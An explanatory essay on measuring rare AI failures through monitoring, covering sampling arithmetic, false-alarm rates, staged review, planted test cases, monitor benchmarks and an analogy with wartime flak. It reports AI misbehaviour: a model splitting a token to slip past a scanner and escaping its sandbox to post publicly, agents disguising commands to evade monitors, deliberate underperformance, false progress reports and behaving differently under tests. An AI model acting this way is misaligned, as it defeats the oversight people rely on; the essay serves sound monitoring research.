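Researchers monitoring real conversations can find more failures by reading more of the conversations that look suspicious, although they can't make the model itself less safe. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and to judge whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

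That is a modest advantage. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates, but suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and a certain failure occurs in 2 of every 10,000 conversations where mood worsens and 1 of every 10,000 where it doesn't. A monitor that reads conversations at random needs about 27,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If it reads only conversations where mood worsens, it needs about 15,000.

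The failure rate among the chosen conversations is too high to represent all traffic. To correct for this, the monitor also reads some of the other conversations and counts each failure as 1 divided by the chance that it would have read that conversation. If it reads half of the suspicious conversations and 1% of the rest, a failure counts as 2 in the first group and 100 in the second. The total is an unbiased estimate of the number of failures in all traffic.

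A stronger signal can make failures much easier to find without making their rate easier to measure. Suppose a million conversations include 100 failures, and a signal flags 10,000 conversations that contain 50 of them. A monitor that reads all 10,000, plus another 10,000 chosen at random from the rest, finds about 50 failures. Reading 20,000 chosen entirely at random would find about two. But the monitor reads only one in 99 of the unflagged conversations, so each failure it finds there counts as 99. There is a 60% chance of finding none there, which gives an estimate of 50 failures, and finding one gives 149. The standard error is 70 failures, exactly the same as with random sampling. The best split, with about 9% of the reading in the flagged group, reduces the standard error only to 54.

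The remaining uncertainty comes from failures the signal doesn't pick out, and a signal based on users' worsening mood would probably miss some serious ones. A user may enjoy flattery, and someone who wanted dangerous instructions may be pleased to get them. If the monitor read only conversations where the user's mood worsened, it would never find these failures, and no weighting could correct the estimate for them.

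### Comparing the methods

The savings below come from different tasks and standards of precision, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Access required | Failures covered | Sample saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search (Wu and Hilton) | Model internals and a formula for the prompts | One chosen token after a random prompt | Better estimates from the same 65,000 runs |
| Less safe source (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights and examples of the behaviour | Harmful, flattering or made-up answers to given prompts | 10–20 times |
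| Trained source (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a score to train on | Chosen events in the answers to a given prompt | Over 800 times in computing cost, for the rarest events |
| Learned questions (Kim and colleagues) | Answers only, with listable questions and a way to mark them | Errors that cluster around certain inputs | Mostly 1–17 times, 156 at best |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions of a model | Coding failures that training made rarer | Roughly 90 times in one example |
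| Worsening mood (Sheahan) | Real conversations | Failures that upset users | Less than 2 times |

The first five methods need a rule or a judge to decide which outputs count as failures, so they measure only kinds of failure that someone has already defined. They may find unfamiliar examples of those kinds, but they will not detect a kind that the rule or judge does not cover.

Sheahan's approach can find unknown kinds of failure, since the judging models had no list to look for. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and reported progress it had not made. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request by writing a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained.

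Amplification can help testers discover failures before release. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes using it to reveal unexpected effects of training that standard tests often miss. The amplified model may also do things the original would practically never do, so a tester who finds a new behavior this way still has to define it and estimate how often the original produces it.

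## What changes when an automated monitor reads every output?

When an automated monitor reads every output, no failure falls outside the sample, but the monitor can still fail to recognise one. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of inspected failures the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, *q*, is the share of harmless outputs it flags. The earlier calculations assumed that *s* was 100% and ignored *q*.

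A monitor that reads a fraction *f* of all outputs and flags a fraction *s* of the failures it reads catches, on average, a fraction *fs* of all failures. By the argument that gave 1/*f* for a perfect monitor, an average of 1/(*fs*) failures happen up to and including the first one it catches. If it reads 1% of outputs and flags 90% of the failures it reads, that average is 111. If it reads everything, the average falls to 1.1. This hundredfold improvement depends on someone being able to tell the real alarms from the false ones.

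### How many alarms are real

Out of *N* outputs, *pN* are failures, and the monitor flags *spN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *q*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives

share of alarms that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *q*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a company's agents complete 100 million tasks, and 100 of the trajectories contain a serious failure. The monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless trajectories. It flags 90 failures and about 100,000 harmless trajectories, so only about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real.

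An alarm from this monitor is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a failure by *s*/*q*, which here is 900. But the odds started at one in a million, so the alarm raises them to only about 1 in 1,100.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 1 in 11,100 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
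| 0.0001% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

Perfect detection would barely help, since it would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 1,000. The false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the failure rate for half of the alarms to be real.

An unchecked alarm is weak evidence of a failure, much like a coastal battery's claim to have shot down a bomber over the sea. If a person takes ten minutes to judge a trajectory and costs $30 an hour, each check costs $5. Checking 100,000 alarms takes eight people a year and costs $500,000, or about $5,600 for each real failure.

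The company can easily measure the false-alarm rate, *q*. Almost every trajectory is harmless, so the share that the monitor flags, 0.10009%, is practically equal to *q*. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many failures there were.

### Reviewing in stages

A company can reduce its reviewers' load by having a cheap monitor read everything, a stronger monitor read what the cheap one flags, and people read what the stronger one flags. Suppose each of the three stages flags 95% of the failures it sees and 1% of the harmless trajectories.

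| Reader | Trajectories read | Failures flagged | Harmless trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 100 million | 95 | 1 million |
| Stronger monitor | 1 million | 90 | 10,000 |
| People | 10,090 | 86 | 100 |

People now read about 10,000 trajectories instead of 100,000, and nearly half of those they flag are real failures. But detection rates multiply across the three readers. Each catches 95% of the failures it sees, so together they catch about 86% (0.95³) and miss 14%.

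At the price used earlier, reading a trajectory of 100,000 tokens with a strong model costs 20 cents. If the cheap monitor costs a tenth of that, the whole arrangement costs about $2.25 million, including $2 million for the cheap monitor. Having the stronger monitor read everything and send its alarms straight to people would cost $25 million and catch four or five more failures, at an added cost of about $5 million each.

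Making the cheap monitor more sensitive is a better use of money. If it flagged 99% of failures and 5% of harmless trajectories, the total cost would rise by about $1 million and between three and four more failures would be caught, at about $280,000 for each additional failure. The cheap monitor's misses matter most because later readers never see them, though they can remove its false alarms.

These figures assume that the readers' errors are independent. If the readers all tend to miss the same well-hidden failures, the failures that the first monitor flags will be the obvious ones, and later readers will catch nearly all of them. The overall detection rate could then be as high as 95%. Shared false alarms, however, increase the workload. If the stronger monitor also flags 10% of the harmless trajectories that the first one flagged, people are back to reading 100,000 trajectories.

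OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for monitoring the company's own agents, followed by a human response. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that need little compute because they work from a model's internal activity. Above them are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

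### The failures that nobody flagged

The single monitor with a 90% detection rate missed ten failures, which are among almost 100 million unflagged trajectories. To find them, the company has to go back to sampling, and the failures are now ten times as rare as before, at 1 in 10 million. A random audit needs about 30 million trajectories for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and still needs 26 million after correcting for the finite size of the batch.

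A strong model could read 30 million outputs for $6 million, as before, while having people read them would cost $150 million. The auditor also has to recognise failures that the monitor missed, so a second copy of the monitor's model would be a poor choice. An automated auditor would also raise its own false alarms, about 30,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

Suppose instead that people audit 10,000 unflagged trajectories and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 of the unflagged trajectories could be failures, or 30,000 in all. The monitor's 90 catches could then be as little as 0.3% of all failures. An audit of this size can show whether the monitor misses a common kind of failure, but it is far too small to estimate the detection rate for one this rare.

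### Planted test cases

A company can measure the detection rate with far less work by planting known failures among the trajectories and counting how many of them the monitor flags. The real failure rate doesn't affect this test, because every planted case is a failure.

If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 82% to 95%. If it flags 300 out of 300, its miss rate is probably below 1%. The tester has to make or collect a few hundred convincing failures, which may be laborious, but does not have to read millions of trajectories.

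The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many failures the monitor missed. If it has flagged 90 real failures and it catches 90% of planted ones, there were probably about 100 real failures, so it missed about ten. But this holds only if the monitor catches real failures as often as planted ones. If it catches only 45% of real failures, there were about 200 and it missed about 110, though the alarms would look the same.

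Planted cases can be easier to catch than real failures. They leave out kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. They may contain clumsy details, such as an obviously invented company name, that lead the monitor to flag them for the wrong reason. A failure written to be clear enough for a test may also be clearer than a real one.

Recorded incidents are more realistic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which got around restrictions during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low in severity.

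Replays have two weaknesses as a measure of the detection rate. The model may not misbehave again when given the same task, as OpenAI notes, so someone has to check whether each replay the monitor didn't flag contained a failure. Recorded incidents also include only failures that someone noticed, so if the monitor and the staff both overlook a subtle kind of failure, there will be no recording of it to replay.

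### How often tested monitors are wrong

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the public collections of test cases for comparing monitors. It pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task. The researchers asked 22 language models, mostly inexpensive ones, to identify the misbehaviour.

The best models missed fewer than 10% of the bad responses and the worst missed about 70%. Models that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation between the two rates was only moderate (−0.54), and some models did worse than others on both.

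The monitors' accuracy depended a good deal on the kind of misbehaviour. They were best at noticing violations of safety rules and permissions, such as compliance with a harmful request. Requiring monitors to quote evidence made them miss fewer of these violations but raise many more false alarms. They often missed cases in which a misleading cue in the prompt had steered a model to the wrong answer, perhaps because no single passage revealed the problem.

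Yang and colleagues also trained a small monitor, and their results illustrate why planted cases have to resemble real failures. Before training, the monitor missed 59% of safety violations in code. After training on such violations, it missed none and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of the coding responses that exploited a loophole in the task. Testing it only on safety violations would not have revealed that weakness.

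Even that 3% would be far too high for a monitor working alone, because it means 3 million false alarms in 100 million trajectories. The test set is also too small to show that a monitor is good enough. A monitor that raised no false alarms on the 1,505 harmless responses could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, twice the rate that produced 100,000 false alarms in the example.

### Monitoring agents as they work

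An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. For example, the long-running model at OpenAI tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran. A monitor that reads every step separately may still miss this. One that reads the whole trajectory is more likely to catch it, especially since the model openly described what it was doing.

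*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on two ways of misusing an agent. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, the agent follows malicious instructions contained in an email or other material it reads. The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic trajectories, including harmless ones for comparison.

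The table shows how much four configurations of Gemma 4 26B caught when they could flag at most 10% of harmless trajectories.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Frequency of checks | Decomposition attacks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | The agent's action | Every agent message | 78% | 82% |
| Whole conversation so far | The intent of the tasks | Every message | 96% | None within the limit |
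| Whole conversation so far | The agent's action | Every agent message | 94% | 99.7% |
| Quotes extracted from the conversation | The quotes | Every agent message, in two calls | 93% | 99.5% |

The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks was the best at catching decomposition attacks but almost useless against injections, where its false-alarm rate never fell below 63%. As with the trained monitor in AutoMonitor-Bench, a high detection rate for one kind of failure did not guarantee a high rate for another.

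In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless trajectories, if a monitor catches 96% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless trajectories, about 91% of its alarms are real. With 100 attacks among 100 million trajectories, the same monitor would raise 10 million false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 100,000 would be real. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark. A monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate could still serve as the cheap first stage of a review.

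Refusals could add to the false alarms. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of the trajectories on most models. If 1 in 1,000 of the company's trajectories contained a harmful request that the agent refused, and the monitor flagged 40% of those, it would raise 40,000 false alarms from refusals alone.

Rereading the whole conversation at every step is expensive. If a trajectory of 100,000 tokens is divided into 50 equal messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes 2.55 million tokens. That costs $5.10, compared with 20 cents for a single reading at the end. Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores at each check for the models they ran themselves. If each score required a full reading, the cost would rise to about $25. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so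 the real difference may be smaller.

A single reading at the end is cheap but may come too late, so Pramod and colleagues also counted how often a monitor raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. For injections, that period typically lasted only two messages. A monitor that checked every tenth message would cost about 60 cents per trajectory, but would run a check during that period in only about one injection in five.

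For decomposition attacks, the period was typically ten messages long, but even the best configuration raised its first alarm during that period only about half the time. Most mistimed alarms were early, often because the monitor reacted to preparatory steps. An early alarm can still prevent harm, but it interrupts the agent before it has done anything wrong, and a reviewer may dismiss it.

### OpenAI's coding agents

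In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor had access to the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. Out of tens of millions of trajectories, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity.

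The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own.

The number of moderate alerts is very small. If there were 30 million trajectories, the monitor raised one such alert for every 30,000. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at that level would have been about 0.003%, a thousandth of the trained monitor's 3% in AutoMonitor-Bench. People can easily check 1,000 alerts. But a monitor that misses a great deal can also have a low alert rate, so the number is reassuring only alongside a measured detection rate.

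OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. This is some evidence of a high detection rate, but only for failures that people notice during their work. If there had been 20 such cases, the result would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14% for such failures.

The monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity, which limits how many failures of that severity the monitored trajectories could have contained. The limit depends on the monitor's detection rate. If there were *D* such failures and the monitor had an independent chance *s* of flagging each one at that severity, the chance that it flagged none of them that way is (1 − *s*)^*D*. The table gives the largest *D* for which that chance is at least 5%.

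| Detection rate | Most failures compatible with no alerts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Zero alerts from a monitor with a 50% detection rate are compatible with four failures, whether the monitor read ten million trajectories or a hundred million. The number of trajectories does matter for predicting how often the same models would fail on similar work in future. If the same monitor raises no alerts on 30 million trajectories, the rule of three limits the failure rate to 1 in 5 million.

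Neither limit holds if the monitor's misses have a common cause. A model that had learned to hide sabotage from the monitor might succeed every time, and the monitor would then raise no alerts however often sabotage occurred. The agent and its monitor also came from the same company and probably had similar training, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

The limits also leave out the 0.1% of traffic that the monitor did not read, which would be 30,000 trajectories out of 30 million. OpenAI said this traffic came mainly from unusual or local setups, so it was not a random sample, and failures could have been more common there. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, later found gaps in the monitor's coverage of OpenAI's agents, as Constantin reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026).

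A clean record for one set of models also does not carry over to the next. In July, OpenAI wrote that the long-running model's failures were new and that its pre-deployment tests had missed them. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, which is another count of zero, over a much shorter period.

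In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI chose which reports to publish, so they do not give a failure rate. By late October it was also testing its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and auditing current internal traffic. The tests can measure how often the monitors catch failures that OpenAI already knows about or can imagine, while the audits might find a kind it hasn't thought of, if that kind is common enough. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists monitoring alongside fixed tests, simulated deployment and audits in which the auditors try to make a model misbehave.

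## How does detecting a failure differ from shooting down a bomber?

A shell that bursts close enough to a bomber brings it down, but a monitor that detects a failure only reports it. Someone still has to act on the report, which may arrive too late to prevent the harm.

### Finding a failure and stopping it

Suppose a service produces a billion outputs a day, 100 of them are failures, and a monitor checks every output and flags 90% of the failures. If the service holds each output until the monitor has checked it, about 10 failures a day reach users. If it delivers the outputs first, all 100 reach users, although the detection rate is the same.

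Holding each output until it is checked makes every user wait. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the service would also block a million harmless outputs a day.

Agents allow a compromise because they work for longer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem. How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly the harm builds up. If an agent starts deleting 1,000 files at ten a second and the monitor takes 20 seconds to react, 800 files survive. If the agent sends a password to a stranger, stopping it 20 seconds later is too late to prevent the harm.

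OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox and posted its results on GitHub. The results concerned a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. This was hard to undo. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model, which had read the post.

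### One repair for every copy

Shooting down a bomber also prevents the attacks it would have made later. Between April and August 1944, American heavy bombers flew 5,479 sorties, or single flights, in high-level raids on the oil refineries at Ploesti in Romania. They lost 223 aircraft, about one for every 25 sorties, according to Werrell. At a constant loss rate, a bomber would fly about 25 more sorties on average, including the one on which it was lost, so each kill prevented about 25 attacks if nobody replaced the aircraft.

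Detecting a failure can be worth far more than shooting down a bomber, because every copy of a model has the same weights and a developer can repair them all at once. In the earlier example, where 100 failures happen a day and a monitor samples 1% of outputs, about 800 failures happen on average before a repair that takes a week is ready. A perfect repair then prevents 35,700 failures over the rest of the year.

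In this example, a faster repair would prevent more failures than a larger sample. Reading 10% of outputs instead of 1% would cut the average number of failures up to the first discovery from 100 to 10, preventing 90. Finishing the repair one day sooner would prevent 100.

OpenAI's response to the long-running model included a repair of this kind. The company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It reports that the retrained model stayed aligned for longer.

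The new safeguards still missed some low-severity cases in OpenAI's replays. In one, after finding that a resource was missing, the model explored other live machines without good reason, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pause and the safeguards but complained that developers respond to misalignment only when it causes a practical problem for a planned deployment.

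Training can also reduce one failure and leave another worse. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares the released o3 model with an earlier version that had no safety training. In a test where an agent was under pressure to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs with the earlier version to 0.7% with the released one. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, misbehaviour such as deliberately answering badly rose from 1.7% of runs to 10.8%.

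The first rate fell by 94.5 percentage points and the second rose by 9.1. If only these two situations mattered, the released model would misbehave more often overall when the second situation was more than about ten times as common as the first.

### Firing again and reading again

A battery that missed a bomber had another chance when it fired again with a new prediction of the bomber's position, but a monitor that misjudges an output will often make the same mistake on a second reading, because neither the text nor the monitor has changed.

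Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures on a first reading, and a company treats an output as suspicious if the monitor flags it on any reading. If the monitor's errors are independent across readings, the chance that it misses a failure on all three of three readings is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If it makes the same errors on every reading, it still misses 20% of failures after three.

The third column of the table shows an intermediate case. The monitor can never recognise 15% of failures and catches 94% of the others at each reading, so it again catches 80% of all failures on the first reading.

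| Readings | Caught with independent errors | Caught when 15% are never recognisable | Caught with fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 84.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 85% | 80% |

In the in-between case, the second reading helps but the third adds almost nothing. Independent errors also add false alarms, so three readings with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would together flag about 3% of harmless outputs.

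Adding a different monitor can help more than having the same one read the output again, even if the new monitor is less accurate. If a second monitor catches only 60% of failures but its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the two together catch 92%. In the in-between case, the first monitor alone could not catch that many, however many times it read the output.

Different monitors miss different failures, as Pramod and colleagues' tests showed. In OpenAI's layered system, for example, a probe of a model's internal activity might detect something that doesn't show in the text. But two monitors with similar training may share many of their errors, in which case the 92% figure would be too high.

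### Searching old outputs again

A company that stores its AI outputs can search them again whenever it has a better monitor, whereas gunners could not fire again at a bomber that had left.

Sheahan tested three generations of OpenAI models as judges of stored conversations. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, mainly because the stronger judges found more of the real problems. The results suggest that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for the job. A company may therefore find some failures it overlooks today by checking the same records with a newer model a year later.

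When a search finds nothing, a second search can also lower the limit on how many failures the first could have missed. If a monitor with a 50% detection rate raises no alerts, that limit is four failures. It falls to one if a monitor with a 90% detection rate then finds nothing in the same outputs.

Stored outputs are even more useful after a discovery. A monitor that samples 1% of outputs misses an average of 99 failures before it finds the first one. Once the developer knows what to look for, it can build a monitor for that one kind of failure and search all the stored outputs. If the new monitor catches 90% of these failures, it finds about 89 of the earlier cases. The developer cannot undo them, but it can warn the people affected and learn which circumstances led to the failure.

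The search covers only conversations the company has kept and is allowed to use. Sheahan searched only the conversations of users whose settings allowed it. If failures are more common in the conversations that nobody is allowed to search, a better monitor will not reveal those failures.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Gunners usually knew whether an aircraft was hostile, though they made mistakes. In September 1944, an American fighter group lost 16 aircraft in a day of attacks on German flak positions, and Werrell attributes one of those losses to Allied guns. Judging an AI output is often harder, because people may disagree about whether it is a failure even after reading it carefully.

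In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking the user's permission instead of taking the obvious next step. Sheahan calls this a borderline breach of OpenAI's rules.

Researchers have to define a failure before they can count failures. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or broke an explicit rule. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had a language model judge 8,600 stored sessions with coding agents. The judge recorded whether a behaviour was present, whether the decision was a "tough call" and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as the release of unreviewed code.

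By that definition, agents weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection and 0.0% of sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. The two groups differed in their users and tasks, so neither figure is a general failure rate for coding agents.

Judges differ even when they have a written definition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses Cohen's kappa to compare two AI judges with human labels. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For hallucination (made-up facts), one judge scored 0.71 and the other 0.89, though the test set was small enough that the 95% intervals overlap.

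Small disagreements about what counts as a failure matter most when failures are rare. Suppose one output in a million is a clear failure and 100 in a million are borderline. A judge that counts 5% of the borderline cases as failures reports six failures per million, and a judge that counts half of them reports 51. Reading more outputs would not bring the two rates closer together.

### Models that recognise a test

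Bomber crews adapted to flak by changing routes and altitudes and by using chaff and jamming. An AI model might similarly fail less often when it detects a test, which would make its measured failure rate too low.

Many models can recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research found several Chinese models doing so and changing their answers. In Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The report gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, which cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator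 once declined to assess another model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to act on that recognition varied independently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on what they believed about oversight.

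*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

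The opposite effect can also occur. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true aim improved its results substantially, and giving it a false aim made them worse. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence revealed both that the benchmark was a test and what it measured.

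Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, and *g* its failure rate in those tests divided by its rate otherwise. Then

measured rate = *p* × (1 − *a* + *ag*)

where *p* is the real failure rate. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, the model recognises every test, and *g* is 7/34, as in the experiment with Fable 5.2. The measured rate is then about 1 in 49,000. A test of 30,000 outputs has only a 46% chance of finding a failure, instead of 95%. If it finds none, the upper limit on the real rate is about five times what the rule of three gives.

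If the model recognises every test and never fails when it does, no number of clean outputs can set an upper limit on its failure rate outside tests. If *g* is above 1, as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest for some tests, the measured rate is too high. A larger sample corrects neither error, just as firing more shells did not correct a bad prediction of the bomber's position.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues begin their simulations with real conversations partly for this reason, and Zhang measured behaviour in real sessions to avoid the problem altogether. Tests for the most dangerous failures are harder to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet do in practice, so a model could reasonably suspect a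 test from the task alone.

### What flak did without shooting anything down

Donald Nijboer, who wrote a book on German flak, calls the figure of 16,000 shells per bomber a "false metric". He says the guns were meant first to make bombers fly higher, and so bomb less accurately, and second to break up formations or force them to manoeuvre.

There is considerable evidence that flak made bombing less accurate. Werrell cites a postwar study of bombing errors by the Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from Britain, between May 1944 and February 1945. The study attributed almost 40% of the errors to enemy guns, and a further 22% to bombers flying higher to counter flak. Air forces in the Mediterranean found that fighters needed 30 bombs to hit a bridge when there was little or no flak, and 150 when it was intense.

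By those figures, 150 bombs would score five hits on lightly defended bridges and one on heavily defended ones, a loss of 80%. Shooting down 5% of the aircraft before they dropped their bombs would have prevented only 5% of the hits. Some of the 80% loss may have other causes, since the Germans probably put the most guns around the most important bridges, which may have been harder to hit anyway.

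Britain's defenders took a similar view of their own guns. Douglas wrote in The London Gazette (1948) that the guns made some bombers turn back and kept the others from bombing at leisure from low altitude. By keeping bombers higher, the guns also helped the night fighters, because the radar of the time worked poorly against low-flying aircraft.

Guns that forced bombers to fly higher could protect their target better while needing more rounds per kill. Nijboer roughly estimates that each extra 5,000 feet of height halved the accuracy of anti-aircraft fire, and that bombing errors were twice as large from 15,000 feet as from 5,000. If accuracy means the chance of a kill, forcing bombers up from 5,000 to 15,000 feet would quadruple the rounds needed per kill. But the bombs would scatter over four times the area, so only about a quarter as many would hit a small target.

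Rounds per kill is still the right number for calculating how much ammunition a kill requires, but it is a poor measure of the guns' value.

### Does monitoring have similar effects?

The number of outputs read per failure found would be misleading in the same way if monitoring prevented failures as well as detecting them. Suppose a model's agents complete 100 million trajectories a day and would produce 100 failures without monitoring, but 80 of those don't happen because the model predicts that a monitor is present. A monitor that reads 1% of trajectories then finds one failure every five days instead of one a day. It reads five times as many trajectories for each failure it finds, even though its presence prevents 80 failures a day.

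Some tests suggest that models can respond this way. In one by OpenAI, an early version of o3 was told not to use code. It considered doing so anyway, reasoned that someone monitoring the conversation would see it, and decided to obey. But a model that behaves well only because it expects a monitor may behave badly when it thinks there is none. In another test, the same version reasoned that nobody could check its answers, wrote "So we can lie", and then considered the risk of a hidden evaluation.

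These examples come from artificial tests. In samples from real use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about oversight or grading in about 0.01% of its internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. The models showed no awareness of the real setting in any confirmed case. Models may think about oversight without writing it down, so the true rates could be higher.

Monitoring can have unwanted effects too. The scanner that blocked OpenAI's long-running model led it to disguise a token, which might be harder for a later monitor to detect. OpenAI also warns that turning caught failures into tests and training against them may favour models that misbehave only when unmonitored. Flak mostly spoiled the aim of hostile aircraft, but a monitor also interrupts harmless work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new safeguards cautious, then adjusted them to reduce needless interruptions.

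None of this gives an estimate comparable to the 40% figure for bombing errors. To get one, a developer could tell a random half of its agents that a monitor is reading their work, then monitor both halves equally. The experiment would have to be large because the failures are rare. If the failure occurs once in a million trajectories and the warning prevents 80% of cases, 10 million trajectories in each half would produce an average of 10 failures without the warning and 2 with it, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance.
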